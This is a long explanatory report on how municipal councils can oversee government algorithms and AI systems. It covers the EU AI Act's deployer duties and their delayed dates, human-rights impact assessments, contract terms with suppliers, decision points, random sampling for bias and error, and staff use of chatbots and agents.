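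In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee routinely takes up the auditor's findings. The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% of the 87 that answered had deployed AI. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then questioned senior officials and published *Use of AI in Government* in March 2025. The committee's main concern was whether the government could carry out its plans. An estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and 21 of the 72 that posed the highest risk had no funding for repairs. About half of the digital and data jobs advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The committee also criticised departments for publishing only 33 descriptions of algorithms by January 2025.

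In Britain, the government must then answer each of the committee's recommendations in a document called a Treasury Minute, stating whether it agrees. The committee cannot force the government to act, but a department must either explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation or set its own deadline for carrying it out. Later progress reports show which promises are still open.

### What national and EU law settles for municipalities

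Much of what a parliament decides about AI reaches residents through their municipality. National law gives municipalities tasks such as paying welfare benefits, and sets the conditions for a benefit or a tax. It requires them to prepare decisions carefully and give reasons. Data protection law limits which personal data they may use. A council cannot relax these rules. But a law that requires a municipality to check welfare claims usually does not specify whether to use a risk-selection system, a random sample or a case worker's judgement, so the council can set terms for that choice.

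The EU AI Act adds rules for the systems themselves. It bans some practices and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, classifies a system as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation, even if a human case handler then takes over. A system that only decides which official should handle an application is not high-risk. The classification guidelines were still in draft in mid-2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, so what counts as high-risk may change.

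A parking scan car does not fit easily into any of the high-risk categories, although it can produce thousands of wrongful fines. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act altogether. The high-risk list therefore doesn't cover every system a municipal council should worry about.

The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A municipality that buys a system is a deployer. If it builds one for its own use, it is the provider as well and has further duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

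- follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and warn the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
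- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

Public authorities must also check that the system is registered in an EU database, and may not use it if it isn't. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for democratic supervision. A council that reviews a system once a year, or an audit office that starts work after complaints, may find that the municipality has already deleted the records it needs. The municipality can keep them longer if data protection law allows it, but somebody has to arrange this before they are deleted.

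Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what this assessment must describe: how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how residents can complain. The body must update the assessment when the facts change. A council would want most of this information before it sets terms.

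### Dates and the long transition

These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July, six days before they were due to apply. The EU justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisors. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

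| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

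If a municipality was already using a high-risk system before December 2027, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to that system only once its design changes significantly, or on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Dutch voters elected new municipal councils in March 2026 for four years. A councillor could therefore serve a whole term while the municipality selects welfare recipients with an old system that the duties don't yet cover.

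The transition can cover new purchases too, because according to the regulation's preamble it depends on when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market. A municipality could apparently buy a copy of an older system in 2029 and still benefit from the transition if the supplier had not changed the design. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged and councils a reason to ask how old a design is. Data protection law and the ban on discrimination apply in the meantime, and a council can demand a rights assessment earlier.

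The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate systems on an organisation's behalf, but it does not require anyone to train the councillors or members of parliament who supervise them.

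The self-assessment that worried the Court of Audit remains. A provider may conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that the provider must enter. The regulator can still ask to see the provider's reasoning and, if it has the staff, check the classification.

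### What the Act leaves to national parliaments

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned the Senate that the Act leaves open when representatives are involved and what public bodies must tell them, even though it may seem to solve every problem with government algorithms. Under the articles on deployers, a municipality sends the results of its rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. It also reports risks to the provider and the regulator, and informs the people affected, but no article requires it to tell the council. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment, but does not mention elected representatives there.

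The Act leaves this out with good reason, because it regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products, and each country's own constitution governs the relationship between a council and its executive. A national parliament can fill the gap, for instance by passing a law that requires the executive to send the council its rights assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. A Dutch council can already request such a document if it knows about the system, so the law would mainly help councils that do not know the system exists. It would add little work for a municipality, because the executive has to write the assessment anyway.

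## What should a council settle before a system is built or bought?

A rights assessment that reaches the council just before a system is first used comes late, because the municipality has usually signed a contract by then. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) lists several phases that come before use: analysing the problem, designing the system, preparing the data, building the model and validating it on new data. A municipality that buys a finished product leaves most of the design, data preparation and building to the supplier, but it still decides which problem to solve and what to require of the product.

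For a system that affects residents, the criterion of reasonable disagreement leads to the following division of work.

| Step | The council decides | The executive reports | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which result it wants | How things stand now | Problem statement with starting figures |
| Alternatives | Which option to pursue | Cost and likely effect of each option | Comparison, including an option without AI |
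| Legal basis | Whether to adopt or change a bylaw | Legal advice, including doubts | Legal memo |
| Data | Which data are off limits | Sources, age and known gaps | Data description |
| Error costs | Which errors are worse, and what limits apply | Expected number of each error | Error estimate |
| Impact assessment | Whether the remaining harm is acceptable | Who took part and what they left open | Full assessment |
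| Purchase | Minimum contract terms | Choice of supplier and technical details | Draft requirements, then a contract summary |
| Decision to proceed | Whether to start, pause or stop | Test results | Decision memo |

Part-time councillors cannot read eight documents for every system. The first five fit into one short paper, which the executive can send them before inviting suppliers to bid.

### The problem and the alternatives

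Dutch municipalities charge for parking to make town centres more liveable, since some visitors then stay away or travel by other means. They use scan cars to raise the share of drivers who pay. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that catching more non-payers is meant to make paid parking work better and so improve the centre. But if more drivers pay and the streets stay as full as before, the scan car has met the officials' target without doing much for residents. The council should therefore decide whether to judge scan cars by the share of drivers who pay or by how liveable the centre becomes. Income from fines cannot be the goal, because Dutch law forbids municipalities to collect more from fines than enforcement costs.

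The executive should also measure the situation before the system starts, since without a starting figure nobody can tell whether things have improved.

An option without AI is often easy to find. For parking checks, an inspector on foot can check number plates digitally with a handheld device. The inspector covers fewer cars an hour than a scan car but can walk around a vehicle, notice a damaged plate or see that someone is unloading. Where drivers don't pay despite frequent checks, the authority suggests clearer signs or more ticket machines. The council can weigh such options only if the executive estimates what each would cost and achieve, including leaving things as they are.

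Municipalities that are short of money and staff may be tempted to skip this comparison. In a guide for Québec municipalities, the Canadian non-profit Open North (2025) warns that without clear guidelines they will probably adopt AI opportunistically or inefficiently. Officials may then start with a product and look for a problem that fits it.

### The law, the data and the cost of errors

The legal memo should state whether the municipality may perform the task, and whether it may do so in this way and with these data. For example, the Australian government could lawfully recover overpaid benefits, but it could not lawfully use Robodebt's income averaging to calculate them.

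A council may dislike an arrangement even if it is lawful. Dutch administrative law allows a municipality to authorise a private company to impose parking fines, collect them and decide on objections. A company with all three tasks decides on objections to its own fines. The council can require the municipality to handle objections itself.

Choices about data can also affect some neighbourhoods more than others. Several municipalities in the authority's study use past fines to find areas where few drivers pay, and check those areas more often. More checks lead to more fines, which can lead to still more checks, and the authority warns that this may cause indirect discrimination. It expects the difference between areas to shrink in the long run if drivers respond by paying. Suppliers told the authority that their route-planning software also guarantees every district a minimum number of checks.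 The council can decide whether past fines may influence where the cars go and how large that minimum should be, and leave the route calculations to the software.

When a council approves a list of permitted data, it should also require the executive to report again after training and explain how each important factor changes the score. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The developers had a good reason to include assets, because the law denies welfare to people with too many. But the trained model rated a person with a debt of around €8,000 as more worth investigating than a person with no debt, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). A council that had approved "assets" would not have expected this. There may be a statistical explanation, but the model may also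 have used debt as a stand-in for something else in the old case files.

A limit on needless investigations, as in the invented welfare example, controls how many people an error affects. The council should also settle how much harm errors may do to one person before somebody steps in. Some municipalities cap the number of parking fines, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers a cap of five a day almost useless. Under that cap, a driver could receive fifteen fines in less than three days, all payable within fourteen days. At the national maximum of €78.80 each, they total €1,182. If the municipality contacts the driver after the third fine, the driver owes about €236 by then. Councillors can choose between these limits without knowing how number-plate recognition works. They can also decide that nobody has to pay while an objection is pending.

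Before purchase, any estimate of errors will be rough. The best available figures may come from other municipalities with the same kind of system, but the authority found that municipalities had very similar problems with scan cars and shared little knowledge about them. The council can ask the executive to call a few municipalities that use the system before writing the requirements.

### How an impact assessment works

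Under European data protection law, an organisation must assess the risks to people before it starts a high-risk use of their personal data. This data protection assessment covers only part of what a council wants to know. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote a broader one for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), which deals with human rights and algorithms. It is a list of questions for a group discussion among people with different expertise, such as the official who wants the system, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the work it will change. In the original version, the group discusses four subjects:

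- why the organisation wants the algorithm, which public values are at stake and what the legal basis is
- which data go in and how the algorithm works
- what staff will do with the output, how they will inform people and when they will evaluate the system
- which fundamental rights the system affects, and whether its benefits justify this

The discussion of rights has seven steps. For scan cars, the group might begin by naming a right, such as the right of disabled drivers to equal treatment. It then looks up the laws that protect this right and judges how seriously the system interferes with it. Scan-car enforcement often goes wrong for holders of a disabled parking card, partly because a photograph may not show the card. Next, the group states the aim, which is to get more drivers to pay, and asks whether scan cars achieve it. It then asks whether a less harmful method would work. Two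 municipalities in the authority's study always check on site before they impose a fine, so a less harmful method exists. Finally, the group weighs the extra cost of these checks against the trouble that wrongful fines cause disabled drivers.

The lawyer and the data scientist can supply facts for the first six steps, but the last step is a political judgement. The IAMA has no pass mark, so the council should read the group's written answers as a record of what officials considered and how they weighed it.

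Councillors can learn most from the parts of the assessment that a summary would probably leave out, such as the alternatives the group rejected, the questions it could not answer, and the safeguards it promised, with the name of whoever must put them in place. The list of participants is useful too, because the group may have underestimated the harm if nobody asked an organisation of disabled drivers. Councillors should also compare the date of the assessment with that of the contract, because officials who have already bought a system have a strong reason to find it acceptable. Councillors can read in confidence any answers that would help people evade checks.

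Municipalities do not always carry out an assessment, and when they do, its quality depends on the people doing it. Some municipalities in the scan-car study could not produce a data protection assessment or anything like it, although the law generally requires one before a municipality uses scan cars. Most of the existing assessments covered parking enforcement as a whole, which made the risks of the scan car itself harder to judge. Open North points out that municipalities may lack the technical resources and in-house skills to assess what AI does. In the United States, municipalities generally have no standardised algorithmic impact assessments, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026).

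The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in the 2021–2022 session that it was drawing up partly compulsory safeguards for algorithms, including a human rights assessment. A council that wants an IAMA, the Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms, should ask for it before the executive invites bids, so that the requirements can include the promised safeguards. This applies until the assessment duty in the EU AI Act takes effect, and afterwards to systems the duty does not cover.

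### Buying a system and depending on the supplier

One respondent to the 2024 survey by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that most organisations rely on their suppliers and cannot test for bias themselves. That is one person's impression, but other evidence supports the claim about reliance. In the scan-car study, even the three municipalities that carried out the parking checks and handled objections themselves had outsourced the computer systems. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* names scattered resources and dependence on vendors as the two main influences on how American municipalities govern AI. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (2026), a paper from the University of Toronto's School of Cities, describes municipalities as entangled with the technology of distant companies that lack local knowledge.

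A municipality can also buy AI without meaning to because, as VNG notes, AI is often one component of a larger software package. An official who orders a new case-management program may not realise that it also ranks the cases. In every software tender, the municipality should therefore ask bidders whether their product contains AI, and the contract should require the supplier to report any AI it adds later.

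Four kinds of contract terms matter most to a council: access to test results, audit rights, notice of changes and exit.

Access to test results means more than regular reports. The authority's scan-car study lists about twenty figures that a municipality might require from its parking contractor, such as the average speed of the car, the scans per hour and the number of fines. The list leaves out the number of fines the municipality later withdrew, so a contractor could report all of these figures and the council would still not know how often drivers were wrongly fined. Even the number of withdrawn fines would be too low an estimate, because some people pay a wrongful fine without objecting. To find those cases, the municipality has to re-examine a random sample of fines, which requires the photographs.

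Municipal staff can test for some kinds of bias without the source code or much expertise, provided the contract allows the municipality to run its own test cases. They can enter two invented welfare files that differ only in, say, the applicant's postcode, and compare the scores.

Audit rights let an independent expert check what the supplier has reported. A municipality should be able to verify, for example, the suppliers' assurance that their route-planning software treats every district fairly. The contract should name the local audit office among those who may investigate, and it should also bind subcontractors, since they often run the part that went wrong. In the scan-car study, only one municipality told the authority that it had carried out both an internal and an external audit.

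The contract should require the supplier to announce changes to the system in advance and to repeat the tests, because a supplier can change a system without selling a new one. If it retrains a model on newer data, for example, the same threshold may flag more people than the council agreed to. VNG also wants municipalities to settle whether a supplier may retrain its models on what users type in.

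Exit terms determine whether a municipality can in practice stop using a system. They should cover the return of its data in a usable format, help with moving to another supplier, and the right to end the contract if the system breaks agreed limits. VNG recommends open standards, which make it easier to change suppliers. If a single contractor handles the scan cars, fines, objections and software, a municipality that wants to leave must replace all four at once.

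### Why these terms are hard to get later

Before the municipality awards the contract, companies competing for the work have a reason to accept conditions. Afterwards, the chosen supplier can refuse a new condition or charge for it. EU procurement law also restricts major changes to a running contract, because other companies might have bid differently under the new terms. As Amsterdam's civil servants found, a municipality may then have to wait for the next tender. Some information is also lost permanently, such as records of rejected cases that nobody required the supplier to keep.

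Suppliers may also refuse to explain a system on grounds of trade secrecy. VNG gives the hypothetical example of a municipality that buys an algorithm to set the taxable value of homes. It hopes to save money, partly because firms that work on a no-win, no-fee basis have driven up the cost of objections. When the municipality asks how the algorithm calculates a value, the supplier refuses to say, citing intellectual property. VNG does not say who could have prevented this, but the official who wrote the requirements could have, and so could a council that had made explanation a condition of every such purchase.

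The supplier has a real interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a valuation model that took years to build. But the municipality has to justify its decisions to residents. In 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a case about home values that a public body must let the person concerned check the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in early 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of an automated result. If a company invokes trade secrets in such a case, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A municipality that accepts full secrecy may therefore be unable to defend its own tax assessments.

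The municipality and the supplier can usually agree on who sees what. Amsterdam's standard contract terms for algorithms, which VNG cites as an example, separate technical details such as source code from the explanation a resident needs and the account of how the supplier made its choices. A supplier can publish the explanation and the account, and show the code only to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. If a bidder rejects even this arrangement, the municipality would have to take the product on trust.

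Cost is the harder problem, because audits, extra reports and help with a transfer take the supplier's time, and bidders will include them in their price. A small municipality has little bargaining power, and strict terms may leave it with one bidder or none. VNG considers the balance between large, mostly American technology companies and local government completely lost, and wants municipalities to deal with the market together. If forty municipalities demand the same error figures, a supplier needs to build the report only once. The terms should also depend on what the system does. A full audit right makes sense for software that selects welfare recipients for investigation, but would waste money on a program that transcribes speech.

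A council can adopt minimum terms once for all systems that affect residents, without negotiating them itself, and require the executive to explain every exception before signing. The executive should still choose the supplier, partly because procurement law requires it to judge bids by criteria announced beforehand. VNG adds that terms are not enough without regular checks and penalties, so the council should also ask who in the municipality will read the supplier's reports.

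### Formal decision points

Several researchers have proposed what product developers call stage gates, fixed points at which a project may continue only if somebody with authority agrees. Tan Yigitcanlar and colleagues at the Urban AI Hub of Queensland University of Technology published a stage-gate model for municipalities in the journal *Smart Cities* in 2026. Human x AI Europe's *Governing Urban AI from the Frontline* (2026), an article by a conference organiser, describes the model as a series of phases with criteria that a system must meet before it moves on. The article draws three questions from the model for every gate: who is responsible when the system fails, how staff will notice that it is getting worse, and how the municipality can go back to what it did before. A project should not proceed without an answer to all three.

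These questions are sensible for a manager, but a well-run system could pass all three even if nobody in town wanted it. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, gives elected representatives a clearer role. It proposes five gates for AI that scores streets or produces images of public space. Before design starts, the project team needs a charter that states which decisions the system may inform and which uses are forbidden. Before it builds or buys anything, the team must have a plan for the data, the evaluation and complaints. Before a pilot, it must document the model and analyse its errors, and unacceptable error rates for a particular group or neighbourhood are a reason to pause. The fourth gate comes after the pilot, and the fifth comes when the municipality decides whether to renew, change or end the system. A council committee authorises high-impact uses and any change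 in the system's purpose. A standing panel of residents reviews disputed criteria and can recommend a pause.

No council appears to have tested either model. Human x AI Europe names no municipality that has used the stage gates, and it describes the details of public participation as underdeveloped. Mushkani illustrates the five gates with an invented street redesign. The studies behind the proposal, all in Montréal, examined how residents judge streets and images. In one, 12 people rated 120 street images, and a model trained on the ratings scored 45,000 others. In another, 25 residents made 2,100 comparisons between pairs of computer-generated images and chose the neutral option in 52% of them. These results give good reason not to reduce residents' opinions to a single score, but they do not show whether a council would stop a project that officials wanted. Mushkani leaves open whether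 anyone would use the power to pause, and which contract terms municipalities could maintain.

The two models are also less independent than they look. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), develops the same checkpoints, and Yigitcanlar was its external examiner. A 2025 framework by Eichholz, a researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, is slightly closer to practice. It divides a municipal AI project into eight phases and puts an assessment of whether AI suits the task before any work on data or purchase. Eichholz drew on the experience of German municipalities and discussed the framework with municipal representatives in two webinars, which falls well short of a trial.

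The case for decision points rests more on reasoning than on results. Decision points take time, and officials may treat them as paperwork if the council always says yes. The American cities that require a council vote on surveillance technology have at least some practical experience with them.

Two decision points seem enough for most councils. The first comes before the executive invites bids, when the council can still choose another option or change the requirements. The second comes after a test but before the system affects residents, when the council can compare the measured errors with the limits it set. The executive can manage the steps in between. The contract has to let the council reject the system at the second point, for instance by making the pilot a separate order that the municipality may end without paying for the rest. Few councillors will vote to stop if the municipality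 has already committed to three years of payments.

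## What must be supervised while a system is in use and when it is evaluated?

When a council approves a system after a test, it approves the system as it worked during that test. Afterwards, the residents, the data, staff habits, the purpose and the supplier's model can all change, sometimes without anyone in the municipality making a decision. Somebody therefore has to check during use whether the system still does what the council agreed to, and the municipality has to ask in the evaluation whether it still wants the system.

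### What can change after approval

Suppose that the municipality in the invented welfare example chose the higher threshold. Each year it investigates 225 people needlessly to find 75 irregular claims, or three people for each irregular claim, which is within the council's limit of four. Then a large employer closes and 2,000 people apply for welfare. Many of them have changing incomes, which were rare in the data used to build the model. The system flags 200 of the newcomers, of whom 20 have irregular claims. The municipality now investigates 405 people needlessly to find 95 irregular claims, or about 4.3 for each, so it exceeds the council's limit even though the software has not changed.

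Changes in the data can be harder to notice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a travel insurer whose system stores foreign-language claims differently. The algorithm makes more mistakes with these claims, and nobody at the insurer knows why. A municipality could have the same problem after it introduces a new application form. Organisations told the authority that poor data quality was the biggest obstacle to reliable results from AI.

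The way staff use the output affects whether the system is lawful. European data protection law generally forbids a computer to take decisions with legal consequences entirely by itself. In October 2024, the authority advised that a risk-selection system escapes this ban if it only picks the files that an official will examine. The Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, lists the conditions the authority attached:

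- the organisation looks for discrimination, and prevents it, before use
- it repeats the test periodically
- legal consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement
- the selection has no other significant effects on the person
- the person can find out about the selection if a decision follows

All of these conditions except the first depend on what happens after approval. If officials begin to accept whatever the computer flags, a lawful system can become unlawful even if its code stays the same.

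The ministry was responding to a study that the consultancies Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners carried out for a network of public service agencies. The agencies told the researchers that an official always examines the file before deciding. This is the agencies' own account, and the ministry warned that the study was too limited to describe public agencies in general. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined the tax authority's selection models in 2025, it found more than a hundred, and for some of them it was unknown whether a person was involved at all. Many of the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no written justification.

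A municipality can count how often its officials disagree with the system. If they almost never do, the system may be very good, or the officials may have stopped checking its results. In an annex to its letter, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the ministry agreed that researchers still need to find out how risk selection influences the way staff handle a file.

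As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out, a municipality that modifies a purchased system or uses it for a new purpose can become its provider under the EU AI Act, which brings heavier duties. The supplier may also change the model, for instance by retraining it on the irregular claims that investigators found. Those claims come mostly from people the old model flagged, so the new model may flag the same kinds of people even more often.

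### Which changes should return to the council?

A change to the system should go back to the council when it undoes a choice the council made, or raises a new choice about which informed people could reasonably disagree. The council doesn't need to hear about a security update or a new server.

| What changes | The executive can handle | The council should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Ordinary growth or decline | Covering a new group, or continuing after errors exceed a limit |
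| Data | Corrections to permitted sources | Adding a new kind of personal data |
| Staff use | Training and work instructions | Attaching a heavier measure to a flag, such as a home visit |
| Purpose | Clearer wording of the same purpose | Any new purpose |
| Supplier's model | Updates that pass the agreed tests | Updates that trade one kind of error for another |

The executive should report a breach of a limit immediately rather than in a yearly report. In the welfare example, the council could then have the executive raise the threshold, or exclude the newcomers until the supplier has improved the model. It could also accept 4.3 needless investigations per irregular claim, which may be sensible in a difficult year, but the council should make that decision.

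### The random sample

The figures so far come only from people the system flagged, so they don't show how many irregular claims it missed, or whether it flags one group of residents more often than their claims justify. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore recommends considering a random sample in many situations. The organisation picks some cases by chance, investigates them whatever their score, and compares the results with those for the cases the system picked. In the authority's example, an insurer sends a randomly chosen 10% of all claims to an inspector.

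Suppose the municipality had drawn 400 of its 10,000 recipients at random, before the employer closed. If 3% of claims are irregular, it would expect to find about 12. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, gives

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.3% and 4.7%, which means between 130 and 470 irregular claims among all recipients. The system found 75, so it missed somewhere between 55 and 395, with 225 as the best estimate. This range is wide, but without the sample the municipality could not have given one at all.

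If the municipality mixes randomly sampled cases with the flagged ones and doesn't tell investigators which are which, they can't assume that the computer had a reason to pick someone. The random cases also bring in kinds of irregularity that the model has never learned to recognise, and the supplier can use them to retrain the model.

However, to find the 12 irregular claims in the sample, the municipality would have to investigate 388 people who did nothing wrong, or about 32 for each irregular claim. This exceeds the council's limit of four, so the council would have to allow the sample separately. The council can reduce the burden by spreading the sample over several years or limiting it to a check of documents. The authority warns that random selection does not justify searching someone's home.

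### Why a small municipality cannot test for unequal treatment alone

If 1,250 of the 10,000 recipients have a migration background and account for 90 of the 300 people flagged, the system flags 7.2% of this group and 2.4% of everyone else, a rate three times as high. The municipality wants to know whether irregular claims are also three times as common in the group.

The sample of 400 would contain about 50 people from the group. If their claims were irregular as often as everyone else's, the municipality would expect to find one or two irregular claims among them. If their claims were irregular three times as often, it would expect three or four. But even at equal rates, about one sample in five would contain three or more by chance, so one or two extra cases are not enough to support or dismiss an accusation of discrimination.

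The same difficulty affects an example the authority uses to explain the method. In it, 95% of the claims an insurer's algorithm selects come from people of one nationality, who account for only 15% of the fraud in the random sample. But in a sample with 12 irregular claims, 15% would be about two people.

If ten such municipalities pooled their samples, they would have 500 people from the group. They would expect to find 15 irregular claims if the group's rate were the same as everyone else's, and 36 if it were three times as high. Chance would be unlikely to explain a gap that large. The municipalities would have to investigate in the same way and agree on what counts as an irregular claim. They could use different systems, because each municipality knows whom its own system flagged and can compare that with the pooled result. Pooling cannot correct for investigators who are stricter with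 one group, so a second investigator should judge some files without seeing names.

The municipalities would also need to know who belongs to the group. Data protection law generally forbids them from processing data on ethnic origin, and the AI Act's exception for testing high-risk systems has strict conditions. A tool called the Selectiviteitsscan offers a way around this. According to the Ministerie van BZK, the government's economic forecasting bureau (CPB) developed it in 2025 with the national statistics office and the benefits agency UWV. They linked UWV's data to the statistics office's records on characteristics such as migration background and sex. UWV could learn whether its algorithm selected some groups more often without seeing this information about individuals. The tool also detects inequalities that arise when people make the selection.

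CPB wants the whole government to have access to the tool, and in June 2026 the ministry was looking into what this would require. Municipalities have a stronger case for access than most national agencies, because their numbers are smaller. But the tool would show them only whether a system flags a group more often. They would still need random samples to find out whether the difference is justified.

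Random samples can also help investigators years later. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used an algorithm to select students for checks on their grants for living away from home. An investigation found discrimination, and the government and DUO apologised. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines algorithms, could analyse random samples from 2014 and 2017 when it studied these checks. If a municipality never draws a random sample, later investigators can study only the cases its system selected.

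### A yearly report on one system

One page of figures and one page of text are enough for a council to follow a system. For the welfare example, the figures might look like this, assuming the municipality draws a new sample of 400 each year.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| People flagged | 300 | 500 |
| Irregular claims found | 75 | 95 |
| Needless investigations per irregular claim (limit: 4) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
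| Irregular claims in the random sample | 12 | 12 |
| Estimate of irregular claims missed | 225 (55 to 395) | 265 (60 to 470) |

The page of text should explain what changed in the population, the data, the staff's work, the purpose and the model. It should also give the cost, the number of complaints and objections, how many of them succeeded, and how often officials disagreed with the system. At the end, the executive should say whether it wants to keep, change or stop the system, and name the official responsible for it.

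Councillors don't need any knowledge of statistics to see from a table like this that the system flagged 200 more people but found only 20 more irregular claims, and to ask the alderman why. They should be more careful with the estimate of missed claims. It rose from 225 to 265, but the ranges for the two years overlap almost entirely, so the actual number may not have risen.

### What auditors found in central government

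Many public bodies would struggle to fill in such a table. The Dutch government's national algorithm framework, the Algoritmekader, brings together the main rules and recommended measures for algorithms and AI, for municipalities as well as ministries. Central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, evaluated the framework at eight central government organisations, including the tax authority and UWV. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarised the results on 28 October.

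Six of the eight organisations had been largely unfamiliar with the framework, and the staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three could provide evidence for most of their algorithm's compliance with privacy law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such an indicator, an organisation can report how much a system is used but not whether it works. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended in *Algoritmes getoetst* that public bodies keep checking for bias during design and use.

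In June 2026, the interior ministry told parliament that it had added the authority's advice on risk selection to the framework. Four months later, the auditors found that most of the organisations in the evaluation hardly knew the framework existed. They also found that it focuses on AI and gives less coverage to other algorithms, such as those for automated risk selection. The auditors suggested a decision tree that would lead staff directly to the requirements for their type of algorithm and its current phase.

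The evaluation covers eight central government organisations, too few for a reliable percentage even at that level. Municipalities may do better or worse, since small ones probably have fewer specialists than the tax authority but also fewer systems to track. A councillor can check how their own municipality is doing by asking the executive which indicator it uses for a particular system and what the latest figure is. Gemeente.nu also mentions an organisation that assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately, which would make such a question easier to answer. The audit service published a second study at the same time, on entries in the algorithm register.

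### Assistants and agents that nobody approved

Everything so far assumes that the municipality knows it has a system. But staff can open a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT in a browser and use it for almost any text task. There is then no list of requirements or impact assessment, and the council has had no chance to object.

Eindhoven recently reported a data leak because employees had uploaded personal data to public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes this to ignorance and convenience, and notes that the extent of the leak was unclear. The risk was known, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had said in a press release, *Caution* (2024), that it had received several reports of employees sharing personal data with chatbots. On its information page *Data breach*, the government tells employers that entering personal data into generative AI can count as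 a breach.

It is harder to say how common such use is. *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (NL Times, 2025) reports on a survey of IT decision-makers that put the share of municipal employees who use AI tools at 55%. It also found that 55% of municipalities had an AI policy and that 63% of respondents didn't know how the tools handled data about residents and the organisation. Uniserver, which commissioned the survey, recommends private AI on Dutch infrastructure, the kind of service it sells. The survey also asked managers rather than employees, who may not tell their managers everything. The results make widespread use plausible, but a council would do better to have its own municipality count how many employees use AI.

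*Local governments are using AI more and more*, by Tan Yigitcanlar and colleagues in IDM, describes a London council where an AI tool cuts the time social workers spend on case notes and assessments by up to 60%. The council kept human review, consent and privacy safeguards. These matter because a case note may determine what happens to a family later. If the tool leaves out something a mother said and the social worker doesn't notice the omission, the next official will decide from an incomplete file. The tool will then have influenced the decision, even though people wouldn't call it a decision-making system.

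Staff can also change the municipality's legal duties without realising it. VNG's *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (2025) warns that a municipality may become a provider under the AI Act if it uses a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Copilot for a high-risk task, for example one that affects access to essential services. If an official asks an AI assistant to rank benefit applications to save time, the municipality may legally have put a high-risk system into use.

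AI agents add another problem because they can act by themselves, for example by operating a browser or making a payment. In February 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expected people to encounter agents without looking for them, since suppliers were building them into browsers and operating systems, as Microsoft was doing with Windows 11. A municipality may therefore acquire an agent through an update to software it already uses. The authority warned that an agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent may delete data or transfer money to the wrong person. It recommends restricting each agent to one specific task, which makes it easier to monitor, and limiting the data it can reach and the actions it can take. Agents that are safe separately can still produce unexpected results together, so the municipality has to test the combination.

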